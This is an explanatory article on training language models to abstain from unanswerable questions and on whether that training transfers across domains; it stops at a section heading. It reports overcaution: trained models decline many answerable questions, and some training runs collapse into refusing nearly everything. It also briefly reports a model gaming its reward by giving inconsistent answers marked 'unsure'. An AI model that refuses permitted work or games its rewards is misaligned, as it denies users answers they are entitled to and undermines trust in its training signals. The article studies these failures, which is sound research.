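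The scenarios call for different skills. Rejecting the question about Ireland leaving the European Union requires knowing that Ireland is still a member. Declining the question about the tank requires noticing that the volume is missing, but no outside facts. Only the obscure question about tax law tests self-knowledge in the narrow sense, because declining it requires a model to estimate its own chance of recalling the answer.

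Models can also become more or less willing to decline questions in general without a change in what they know. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that, after an example of an unanswerable question was added to their prompts, 13 models declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. Their earlier answers to those questions averaged 0.70 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well an answer matches the reference, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer. The difference could be due to chance, although the models may have had a modest tendency to drop weaker answers. The example seems to have made the models decline more without making them much better at choosing which questions to decline.

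A test can detect this by asking each question in two versions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models this way on Arctic science. One version lists the right answer among the options, and the other replaces it with another wrong answer, so abstaining is correct. A model that only becomes more willing to decline will improve on the second version and get worse on the first, whereas a model that gets better at telling the two apart can improve on both.

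The weak correlations between scenarios don't rule out a shared ability. When nearly all models score close to 100% or close to zero on a scenario, there is little variation to correlate with other results. Errors by the judge weaken correlations further, and two models with equally good self-knowledge can score very differently if one has a much higher threshold for answering. These effects could hide a shared ability, but the published results give little positive evidence that one exists. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which declines unanswerable riddles will also point out a missing dose, or abstain on a point of tenancy law that it can't answer correctly.

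## Does training a model to abstain in one domain carry over to others?

A developer who trains a model to decline questions it can't answer can't collect examples from every subject that users will ask about. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether this training carries over to new subjects. In some tests the model handled unfamiliar subjects much better, and in others it declined most of the questions it had answered correctly before the training.

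### From trivia to arithmetic

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with P(IK), a model's trained estimate of whether it will answer a question correctly. They trained their 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA alone, then checked its predictions on arithmetic, guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), writing Python functions, and school mathematics (GSM8K). For comparison, they also trained a version on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

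| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Ranking carried over better than calibration, most clearly on arithmetic. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems even better than trivia questions, perhaps because hard sums are easier to recognize than hard trivia questions. But its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.19, and adding arithmetic to the training cut this to 0.04. The trivia-trained version already had the problems in nearly the right order, and its error was mostly in the level of confidence. On LAMBADA it gave almost every passage a low P(IK), and its Brier score was 0.43, far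 worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every passage.

On new tasks the model was mostly underconfident, so a system that declined whenever P(IK) fell below 50% would have abstained too often. Training on more tasks didn't eliminate the miscalibration. On GSM8K, the version trained on four tasks was better calibrated but overconfident.

A developer can correct a badly placed threshold with some marked examples from the new subject, but can't repair a bad ranking that way. Apart from arithmetic, the AUROCs for the trivia-only version were between 0.61 and 0.69, only a little better than chance, though they improved with model size. Transfer is easier between similar tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a correctness probe worked well when moved between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

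### Writing "I am unsure" into the training data

P(IK) is a separate score that someone still has to turn into a decision about whether to answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to express doubt in the replies themselves. The method first asks the model every training question once and compares its answer with the reference answer. A question about which river runs through Kilkenny goes into the "certain" set if the model correctly answers the Nore, and into the "uncertain" set if it answers the Barrow.

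The researchers then write a target reply for each question. It contains the right answer, a follow-up question asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its internal knowledge, and either "I am sure" or "I am unsure". They then *fine-tune* the model (train it further) to reproduce these replies. When the trained model is used, it answers a question, gets the same follow-up, and responds with one of the two phrases. Another version replaces the answers in the uncertain set with an expression of uncertainty, so the model learns to decline outright.

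One answer per question is a crude test of knowledge. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, that question will be sorted into the set of wrong answers 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as uncertain. This method sorts questions without reference answers, but the cutoff at one half is arbitrary. If a model knew 90% of the answers, at least 40% of its training questions would be marked uncertain even though it knew the answers.

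The R-Tuning paper tested transfer on two datasets, MMLU's academic questions and ParaRel's fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, by training on half of the subjects in each. The main measure was *average precision*, which ranks answers from most to least confident and averages the share that are right up to each point. On the unseen subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, it scored 77.4 against 67.4 on MMLU and 77.3 against 64.1 on ParaRel. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel, 74.6 against 78.1.

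Zhang and colleagues also trained on five datasets together and found higher average precision on a sixth, HaluEval. They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The unseen subjects came from the same datasets as the training subjects and had the same format. The biggest lead, on ParaRel, is due in large part to a weak baseline, since ordinary tuning did much worse on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one. Average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, because even ranking its answers at random gives a score about equal to its accuracy. The paper's accuracy figures for R-Tuning count only the questions the model answered, so they can't show whether it abstained too often.

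### Labels from the model's own disagreement

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) kept the general method but changed the labels. They drew ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, grouped them by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings varied. If it was above a threshold, the target reply was "I don't know the answer"; otherwise, it was the model's own usual answer. The labels required no reference answers, though the researchers used some to choose the threshold.

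They trained on 2,000 questions at a time from one of four datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, the biomedical set BioASQ and SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages) and tested on the others. The model never saw the passages. To count over-abstention as well as errors, they measured how far the model was from answering everything correctly:

$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{\frac{I^2+(N-C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

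where $N$ is the number of questions, $C$ the number of right answers and $I$ the number of wrong ones. A perfect model scores 0, a model that gets everything wrong scores 1, and a model that declines everything scores 0.71.

On unfamiliar datasets, the average distance for short answers (lower is better) fell from 0.525 without training to 0.473 with the better of two methods for grouping answers. For full-sentence answers, it fell from 0.425 to 0.406. R-Tuning lowered the distance only to 0.508 for short answers and raised it to 0.438 for full-sentence answers.

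For full-sentence answers, semantic-entropy training on any other dataset improved results on SQuAD and Natural Questions, where the original model did poorly, but worsened them on TriviaQA, where it did best. Part of this pattern comes from how the distance is measured. If the original model answered everything, its distance of 0.702 on short SQuAD answers means that it got about 30% right. It could then lower its distance to about 0.65 by declining half of the questions at random. The trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.63, so a good part of the improvement did not require self-knowledge.

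The short answers on Natural Questions are better evidence. The original distance there was 0.574, and random refusals could lower it only to about 0.568. Training on the other datasets lowered it to between 0.511 and 0.516, so the model must have been declining questions it was more likely to get wrong, even though it had learned to decline on other datasets.

### When supervised training transfers badly

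An and Xu (2025) ran a harder test of both methods in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel's fill-in-the-blank facts and tested it on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the science questions of SciQ. R-Tuning did very well on ParaRel itself. It chose well which questions to decline, and the share answered correctly fell only from 48.8% to 40.5%. But on TriviaQA that share fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, and on SciQ from 65.3% to 14.6%. Semantic-entropy training did as badly, with 24.0% on TriviaQA and 9.2% on SciQ.

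With a penalty $L$ of 1 point for each wrong answer, the original model would score about 37 points per hundred TriviaQA questions if it answered them all. After R-Tuning, it could score at most 26, even with no wrong answers. R-Tuning could raise the TriviaQA score only if $L$ were more than about 1.3.

The choice of training questions seems to matter a great deal. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on TriviaQA instead of ParaRel. It scored the model from 0 to 100, using the harmonic mean of one number for answering questions that the original model got right and another for declining those it got wrong. R-Tuning scored 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, compared with 43.5 and 39.5 after training on ParaRel in An and Xu's study. Trivia covers more subjects than ParaRel and looks more like ordinary questions, but the two studies also graded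 answers differently.

Even after training on trivia, R-Tuning had little advantage in one of the two models, Qwen3 8B, over telling the untrained model to abstain when uncertain. R-Tuning scored 58.7 on Natural Questions, 59.3 on SciQ and 21.0 on SimpleQA, while the instruction alone scored 59.8, 57.6 and 19.5.

An, Lou and colleagues improved the results by removing doubtful training examples. They trained a probe to separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, then kept only the quarter of the remaining questions that lay furthest from the probe's dividing line. This removes many lucky guesses and borderline cases. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 58.7 to 64.0 for Llama and to 61.6 for Qwen. The main results include only combined scores, not the share of questions answered correctly, so they don't show how many right answers the models lost through training.

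*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues as showing that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalises poorly across domains and models.

Training can also fail to carry over when a model must judge whether a document, rather than its own memory, contains the information needed to answer a question. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to make this judgment using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The trained model was right 91% of the time on the dataset it had trained on, but averaged only 69% on three others. The untrained model averaged 71% on those three when asked to make the same judgment, so the training slightly reduced average accuracy outside its own dataset.

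The researchers compared this with a fixed direction in the model's activations, the difference between its average activations on sufficient and insufficient passages. The direction's accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 80.2% on new datasets. But they reset its threshold to the median score on each new dataset, which works because exactly half of the test passages were sufficient. They didn't correct the fine-tuned model this way, so some of its drop on new datasets may come from a misplaced threshold despite a reasonable ranking, as with P(IK) on arithmetic.

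### Rewards with three outcomes

In supervised training, someone decides in advance which questions the model should decline. In reinforcement learning, the model tries various replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These scores correspond to the earlier decision rule with $L = 1$ and a threshold of 50%.

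The training method compares each reply with the average for a group of replies to the same question. Suppose the model replies eight times to a question it can't answer, with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". If only right answers are rewarded, all eight replies score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the average is −0.875, so the abstention is 0.875 above average and training reinforces it. If six replies are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.625 and the abstention falls below it. Abstaining beats the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so whether training reinforces it depends on how often the model answers that question correctly.

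An and Xu's results suggest that reinforcement learning also transfers better. In their own method, FISCORE, the model gives an answer and marks it "sure" or "unsure", and the researchers count "unsure" as declining. They draw ten replies to each question and group the answers by meaning. If at least five replies agree with an answer, the model earns a reward for saying "sure", and otherwise for saying "unsure". Correct answers earn a second reward. Without this second reward, the model learned to earn the first by giving inconsistent answers and marking them "unsure", so it declined almost every question.

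This table gives the percentage of all questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly after training on ParaRel.

| Test | Before training | R-Tuning | Semantic entropy, supervised | Semantic entropy, reinforcement | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8 | 40.5 | 45.9 | 35.1 | 59.4 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 26.3 | 24.0 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 21.7 |
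| SciQ | 65.3 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |

The two semantic-entropy columns are the most informative comparison because the researchers used the same training data for both. The model lost about two-thirds of its right answers on TriviaQA after supervised training, but less than a third after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model also scored higher on declining questions that the original model got wrong (60.2 against 50.7), so it wasn't just more willing to answer.

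FISCORE kept most of the right answers on TriviaQA and SciQ. The published scores imply that it gave at most about 19 wrong answers per hundred TriviaQA questions, down from about 32 before training. With the penalty $L$ at 1, that raises the score from 37 to at least 42. On SciQ, the score at that penalty stayed about the same. This is transfer from a narrow set of facts to general knowledge, although some of it may come from the reward for right answers, which the other methods lacked.

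### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning for questions that lack necessary information or contain a false premise. When a question has no answer, the model earns 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing, as judged by a second model. When the question does have an answer, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. (Following the required format earns a further point in both cases.)

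Let $u$ be the chance that something is missing from the question, and $p$ the chance that the model would answer correctly if nothing were. Declining with a correct explanation earns $u-(1-u)$ on average, and answering earns $(1-u)p$. Declining is therefore better only when

$$2u-1>(1-u)p$$

Under Abstain-R1's reward, a model that is certain a question has an answer ($u = 0$) should always guess, even if it has no idea what the answer is. TruthRL's reward would favor abstaining in that case. Abstain-R1 therefore trains a model to notice defective questions but discourages it from admitting that it has forgotten a fact.

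Liang and colleagues began with supervised training on 4,600 examples from AbstentionBench, in subjects from mathematics to medicine. They then used reinforcement learning on SUM, which has 50,000 pairs of mathematics problems, choosing the unanswerable version about 30% of the time. On a test built from the same sources, the trained Qwen 2.5 3B declined to answer 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and got 57.2% of the answerable ones right, up from 48.8%.

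Transfer was much weaker on Abstain-QA, which the model had never seen in training. It declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%. Its accuracy on the answerable ones barely changed (52.9% to 53.3%), and its unnecessary refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%, so the increase in refusals was small but mostly limited to unanswerable questions. On the third benchmark, SelfAware, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. Liang and colleagues give no results for SelfAware's answerable questions, so this rise could simply reflect a general reluctance to answer.

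The model needed the unanswerable problems to learn to abstain. A version trained without them got 67.5% of the answerable questions right but declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. Training only on solvable problems rewards a model for producing a solution every time, so it learns to invent missing conditions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), which introduced SUM, calls this side effect the "hallucination tax".

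The same study reports that mixing a small share of unanswerable mathematics problems into the training also made models more willing to decline factual questions. That would be transfer across both subject and type of question. But according to Liang and colleagues, who followed the study's practice, its results for SelfAware were refusal rates. Without accuracy on the answerable questions, we can't tell from those rates whether the models had learned to recognise unanswerable factual questions or had become more cautious about facts in general.

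### One payphone problem

Abstention can transfer between subjects after training on very little data when the questions have the same defect. *AbstentionOPSD* trained Qwen3 models on a single problem that asks for the cost of a 36-minute phone call but gives only the rate after the sixteenth minute.

The training uses two copies of the same model. One reads only the problem and writes replies. The other stays frozen and also sees an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. At each token of a reply, training pulls the first copy's probabilities towards those of the second:

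$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{instructed}}\big)_t$$

where $T$ is the length of the reply and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Ten rounds of this, with 32 replies each, were enough.

The researchers tested the 4-billion-parameter model on history, science and mathematics questions from AbstentionBench, some answerable and some with the necessary context deleted. The share it handled properly rose from 63.0% to 83.3%. Training on 672 unanswerable problems did no better. Across the whole test, including problems more like the payphone one, the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it declined 3.2% of them, up from none. That loss is small compared with the gain on unanswerable questions, where its success rate nearly doubled from 47.0% to 86.1%.

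When the researchers put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that, the score on the history, science and mathematics questions fell to 57.3%. The benefit therefore came from the missing information, not the extra practice. Training on problems without mathematics also raised the overall score, from 66.9% to about 81% on average.

The result is less surprising because the untrained model already scored 77.8% on the same questions when instructed to abstain. It could therefore recognise most of the gaps, and training mainly removed the need for the instruction. Another reason is that the payphone problem worked better than the six other unanswerable problems the researchers tested. It raised the overall score to 87%, while four of the others raised it to between 82% and 84% and the remaining two had almost no effect.

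### Comparing the results

The next table lists some of the main transfer tests. The last column matters because it is easy to make a model refuse more often, and a fair test of judgement would also compare models at equal coverage.

| Method and model | Trained on | Tested on | Change | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, LLaMA 13B | Half of MMLU's subjects | The other half | Average precision 67 → 77, compared with ordinary tuning | Only for questions the model chose to answer |
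| Semantic-entropy tuning, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions, short answers | Distance 0.57 → 0.52 (lower is better) | Included in the distance |
| R-Tuning, Llama 3 8B | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Right answers 68% → 26% | Reported |
| FISCORE, Llama 3 8B | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Right answers 68% → 62%, with fewer wrong ones | Reported |
| Probe-filtered tuning, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Combined score 59 → 64, compared with R-Tuning | Not reported separately |
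| LoRA, Qwen 2.5 7B | One set of passages | Three other sets | Right judgements 71% → 69%, compared with asking | Not applicable: the model only judged passages |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen 2.5 3B | Questions with missing or false information | Abstain-QA | Correct refusals 30% → 40% | 53% before and after |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen 2.5 3B | Questions with missing or false information | SelfAware | Correct refusals 82% → 91% | Not reported |
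| AbstentionOPSD, Qwen3 4B | One payphone problem | History, science and mathematics | Handled properly 63% → 83% | 91% → 87% on the whole test |

All of these models are small, so the numbers say little about how well abstention training transfers in the largest current ones.

### A general habit, or marks of the training questions?

Abstention training could work by teaching a model to decline when its internal uncertainty is high. A model that learned this on trivia should also decline tenancy-law questions it is likely to get wrong, even if they look nothing like the trivia questions. Whether it declines a given question should also change as its knowledge changes.

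The model could instead learn surface features of the questions it was trained to decline. If the trivia questions it got wrong usually mentioned a year, it might learn to decline any question with a year in it. It would then decline a question about the Residential Tenancies Act 2004 that it could answer, and make up an answer to a question about deposits because that question had no year in it. If so, transfer should depend on how closely the new questions resemble the training questions. Training on several sources should help, because a feature that predicts wrong answers in one source often doesn't in another.

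Kadavath and colleagues have good evidence that their model relies on more than a question's surface features. It gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the same question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had trained the model on questions without articles. Extra text alone doesn't explain such a rise, because irrelevant hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK) on mathematics questions.

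Their evidence that the predictor relied on the model's own knowledge is weaker. They trained two models, A and B, to predict which trivia questions they would get right themselves and which the other would. In predicting B's successes, B had an AUROC of 0.872 and A had 0.846. In predicting A's successes, both had 0.863. If training mostly connected a model's own uncertainty to the output, each model should have been clearly better than the other at predicting its own successes.

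In the passage experiment by Luo, He and colleagues, the LoRA model trained on one dataset, RepLiQA, judged 99.7% of that dataset's test passages correctly but only 57% to 69% of those in the other three. A model that had learned to tell in general whether a passage answers a question would be unlikely to do so well on one dataset and so poorly on the others. The LoRA model more likely learned surface features peculiar to how RepLiQA's unanswerable questions were made, although the fixed threshold may have exaggerated the drop.

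Training on several sources should make a model rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them, but the evidence is mixed. Adding three tasks to the P(IK) training raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.62 to 0.75, but one of the three was arithmetic, which is close to what GSM8K tests. When Tjandra and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions together, the distance on SQuAD for short answers was 0.612, compared with 0.608 for TriviaQA alone. More sources don't guarantee better transfer, at least among datasets that are already similar.

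Luo, Wang and colleagues approached the question from the training data. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would change the model's behaviour:

$$\text{influence}(z)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $f$ is the model's tendency to abstain on a chosen set of questions, $\ell(z)$ is its error on training example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight should increase abstention.

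In a study of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, researchers chose the 2.5% of training examples with the most extreme influence on the models' answers to unanswerable questions and questions with a false premise. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their replies with abstentions and retraining raised abstention strongly, and more than doing the same to random examples. Many of the chosen examples were themselves about things that can't be known, such as the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*.

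The gains were largest on the two targeted kinds of question and much smaller on subjective questions and those with missing context. If the models had learned a single link from uncertainty to abstention, the gains should have been more even. But the researchers had picked the examples for their effect on those two kinds, so uneven gains were partly to be expected. The models may also have learned something between the two accounts, a separate habit for each way a question can fail. That would fit the varied results across AbstentionBench's scenarios.

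Rewriting random examples gave relatively broader gains. Most random examples are ordinary requests, and a model that learns to decline those may just become more reluctant to answer. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) reports an extreme case. Yin trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to reject causal claims that the evidence didn't support, and it wrongly rejected only 1.1% of sound claims. When Yin scrambled the training data so that claims and verdicts no longer matched, the model rejected 91.1% of sound claims. Nearly all the sound claims resembled the training data, so the experiment doesn't test transfer. The same scrambling would be a useful control in studies of transfer, because it shows how much refusal comes merely from training on refusals.

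The payphone result is the hardest to explain by surface marks. After training on one unanswerable problem and no answerable ones, the model declined history questions with missing context and still answered nearly all of the complete ones. It could have learned to abstain from everything, or from anything about phone calls. The likely explanation for the result is that the model could already detect missing information, as its response to the instruction showed, and needed only a little training to act on it.

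Missing facts are harder because the model has to judge whether it will recall the answer, and nothing in the question shows that it won't. If its internal signal of this is weak, a model trained with supervision on a narrow dataset may more easily learn which kinds of fact it tends to miss. This would explain why training on ParaRel did so much damage on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning on the same data did less damage, perhaps because it trains on replies the model itself produced, but no experiment here isolates the reason.

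A developer who trains a model on incomplete arithmetic problems can therefore reasonably hope that it will recognize when a tenant asking about a notice period hasn't said how long the tenancy has lasted. The developer has much less reason to expect the model to recognize that it doesn't know what the notice period is.

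## Has a trained model learned to judge its knowledge, or only to refuse more often?

A model that refuses questions at random will make fewer mistakes without learning which questions it can answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. If it instead refused half of them at random, it would give about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It would make half as many errors, but about 40% of its answers would still be wrong.

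A fall in wrong answers after abstention training is weak evidence of self-knowledge. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

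### Comparing models at equal coverage

To solve this, they compare the two models' risk at the same coverage. They count how many questions the trained model answers. Then they have the starting model answer every question, score its answers with a separate confidence estimator, and keep the same number of its highest-confidence answers.

If the trained model still has the lower risk, it must be giving better answers or choosing better which ones to withhold. An exact formula separates the two:

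$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r$ is the risk, $c$ the coverage and $r_0$ the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. *Answering ability*, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *Distinguishing ability*, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong.

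Take the starting model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and three invented ways of declining 30 questions.

| Method | Declined, originally wrong | Declined, originally right | Net corrections | Wrong answers left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 12 | 18 | 0 | 28 of 70 | 40% |
| Confidence threshold | 24 | 6 | 0 | 16 of 70 | 23% |
| Abstention training | 24 | 6 | 4 | 12 of 70 | 17% |

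For the last row, the formula gives 0.571 − 0.057 − 0.343 = 0.171. The trained model has a lower risk than the confidence threshold only because of the four corrected answers. The two methods were equally good at selecting which questions to decline.

### Where TruthRL's advantage came from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, the reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions as zero. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, nine combinations in all. The table shows the average distinguishing ability. The figure for random declining is the starting models' average error rate, calculated from the published risks.

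| Way of choosing what to decline | Declined questions the starting model got wrong |
|---|---|
| At random | about 55% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL had clearly learned to judge its knowledge, since declining at random would have given a score of about 55%. But judging the untrained model's answers by semantic entropy, which measures how far ten sampled answers differ in meaning, worked just as well. TruthRL's average risk was still lower, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answers had improved. Net corrections came to 5.1% of the answers it gave.

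The choice of comparison matters a great deal, because TruthRL would have seemed to gain a lot of self-knowledge if it had been compared with the average token probability, which was hardly better than chance.

The scoring slightly favours semantic entropy. Declining a question counts as a good decision if the *starting* model got it wrong, and semantic entropy is measured on exactly that model's answers. TruthRL has to judge what it can answer after training, although it still gets credit for wrongly declining a question it has learned to answer. The near-tie is therefore good evidence that training added little judgement, but not that it added none.

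### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer could train only for accuracy and use a threshold to decide when the model should abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried this, rewarding right answers and penalising everything else, then using a probe to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong.

The table gives average risk over the nine combinations, at the coverage of the method named in each row. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

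| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | Accuracy training with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to the model they started from. At these coverages, a developer would have had fewer wrong answers by using the threshold instead of abstention training.

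The result against TruthRL is much closer. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, accuracy training with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That lead came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, where it was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower.

None of these comparisons tested a new domain. The researchers trained each model separately on each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. They also fitted the probe to marked answers from that dataset, and probes often transfer badly, so the probe might lose its advantage in a new domain such as tenancy law. Semantic entropy needs no marked answers, which makes it a natural choice for an unfamiliar subject, but nobody has compared it with abstention training on one.

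### More abstention and far fewer attempts

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested abstention with questions about the video game Minecraft. Models could read passages from the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The passages covered 700 of the questions. Another 300 asked about features that the wiki documented only later, such as the protection that copper horse armour gives.

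For those 300, the *correct abstention rate* is the share on which the model replies that it lacks the information. A reply that the item doesn't exist counts as a failure, because the model has no basis for that claim. For example, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give 0 points, but the armour gives 4. For the other 700, the *attempt rate* is the share that the model tries to answer.

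Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen 2.5 3B that other researchers trained to answer only from supplied documents. Its correct abstention rate was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Missing passages explain little of this low attempt rate, since the search found the relevant passage for 91% of those questions.

Most models in the study attempted over 95% of the answerable questions. If the original Qwen model attempted nearly all of them, random refusals that cut its attempts to 43.6% would also have raised its correct abstention rate to about 72%. Random refusal could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The rest suggests that the training taught the model some judgement.

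Thakur and colleagues found the same pattern in Trust-Align 7B and in Abstain-R1, the model trained to name what is missing from a question. All three models declined both answerable and unanswerable questions more often. The three models' results were on or near the best trade-offs other models had already reached. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off had a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and still attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions.

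Supplying the wiki passages, by contrast, raised the average correct abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4% and the average attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A general reluctance to answer can't raise both rates, so the models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart with the passages, at least on this one game.

Letting models search again when they classified the passages as insufficient lowered the correct abstention rate to 46.4% and barely improved accuracy. Larger models answered more accurately but weren't reliably better at reporting that information was missing.

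### Why training can slide to one extreme

Training can also push a model into answering everything or declining everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out where the dividing line should be. With a penalty of $L$ for a wrong answer, answering pays better on average than declining only when

$$L<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the earlier decision rule rearranged, except that $p$ is now the model's average success rate on the training questions. When that rate is 70%, the break-even penalty is about 2.3.

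The average matters because a model has no separate setting for each question. An update that makes it more likely to decline one question tends to make it more likely to decline others. If declining scores better overall, training on the hard questions can make the model decline easy ones too.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that got 70.1% of the problems right. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up declining nearly every problem in both runs. With a penalty of about 2.9, it kept answering in the only run, although that penalty is above the initial break-even point. This is probably because training improves the model's mathematics, and at a success rate of 75% the break-even penalty rises to 3. For this to happen, the model has to improve before its attempts become too rare to learn from.

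They isolated this effect on a logic task with the same kind of payoffs, where the safe option was an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". In the control runs, they rewarded attempts at random, at the starting success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs that rewarded only valid attempts, five recovered and two were undecided. All the models were small and many settings had only one run, so the threshold is a rough guide.

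The state of the model before reinforcement learning can matter as much as the reward. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search Wikipedia and answer questions that take several steps. In some runs, the model was first trained on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model, while other runs started without this step. The table shows how often the model refused after training.

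| Training | From scratch | After worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Refusing earns 0.2 points | 92.1% | 23.9% |
| 30% of training questions unanswerable | 52.2% | 1.8% |

When training started from scratch, even a reward of 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9% of the time and give no right answers. A model that hasn't learned to search probably succeeds so rarely that refusing brings more reward, and once it always refuses, it gets no practice at searching. After training with the same mixture of unanswerable questions, one model refused half the time and the other almost never did.

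Zhang, Fan and colleagues avoided the collapse by tying the reward for refusing to the model's estimated success rate on each question. After the worked examples, 66.2% of the answers it gave were right, up from 55.9% with no reward for refusing. But the model trained without that reward answered almost every question, so the two had different coverage. In a closer comparison, a version of their method answered 77.5% of the questions and got 66.4% of those right, while a model trained with a fixed reward of 0.2 answered 76.1% and got 64.9% right. The adaptive reward seems to have made training much more stable but improved the model's judgement only slightly.

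### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed
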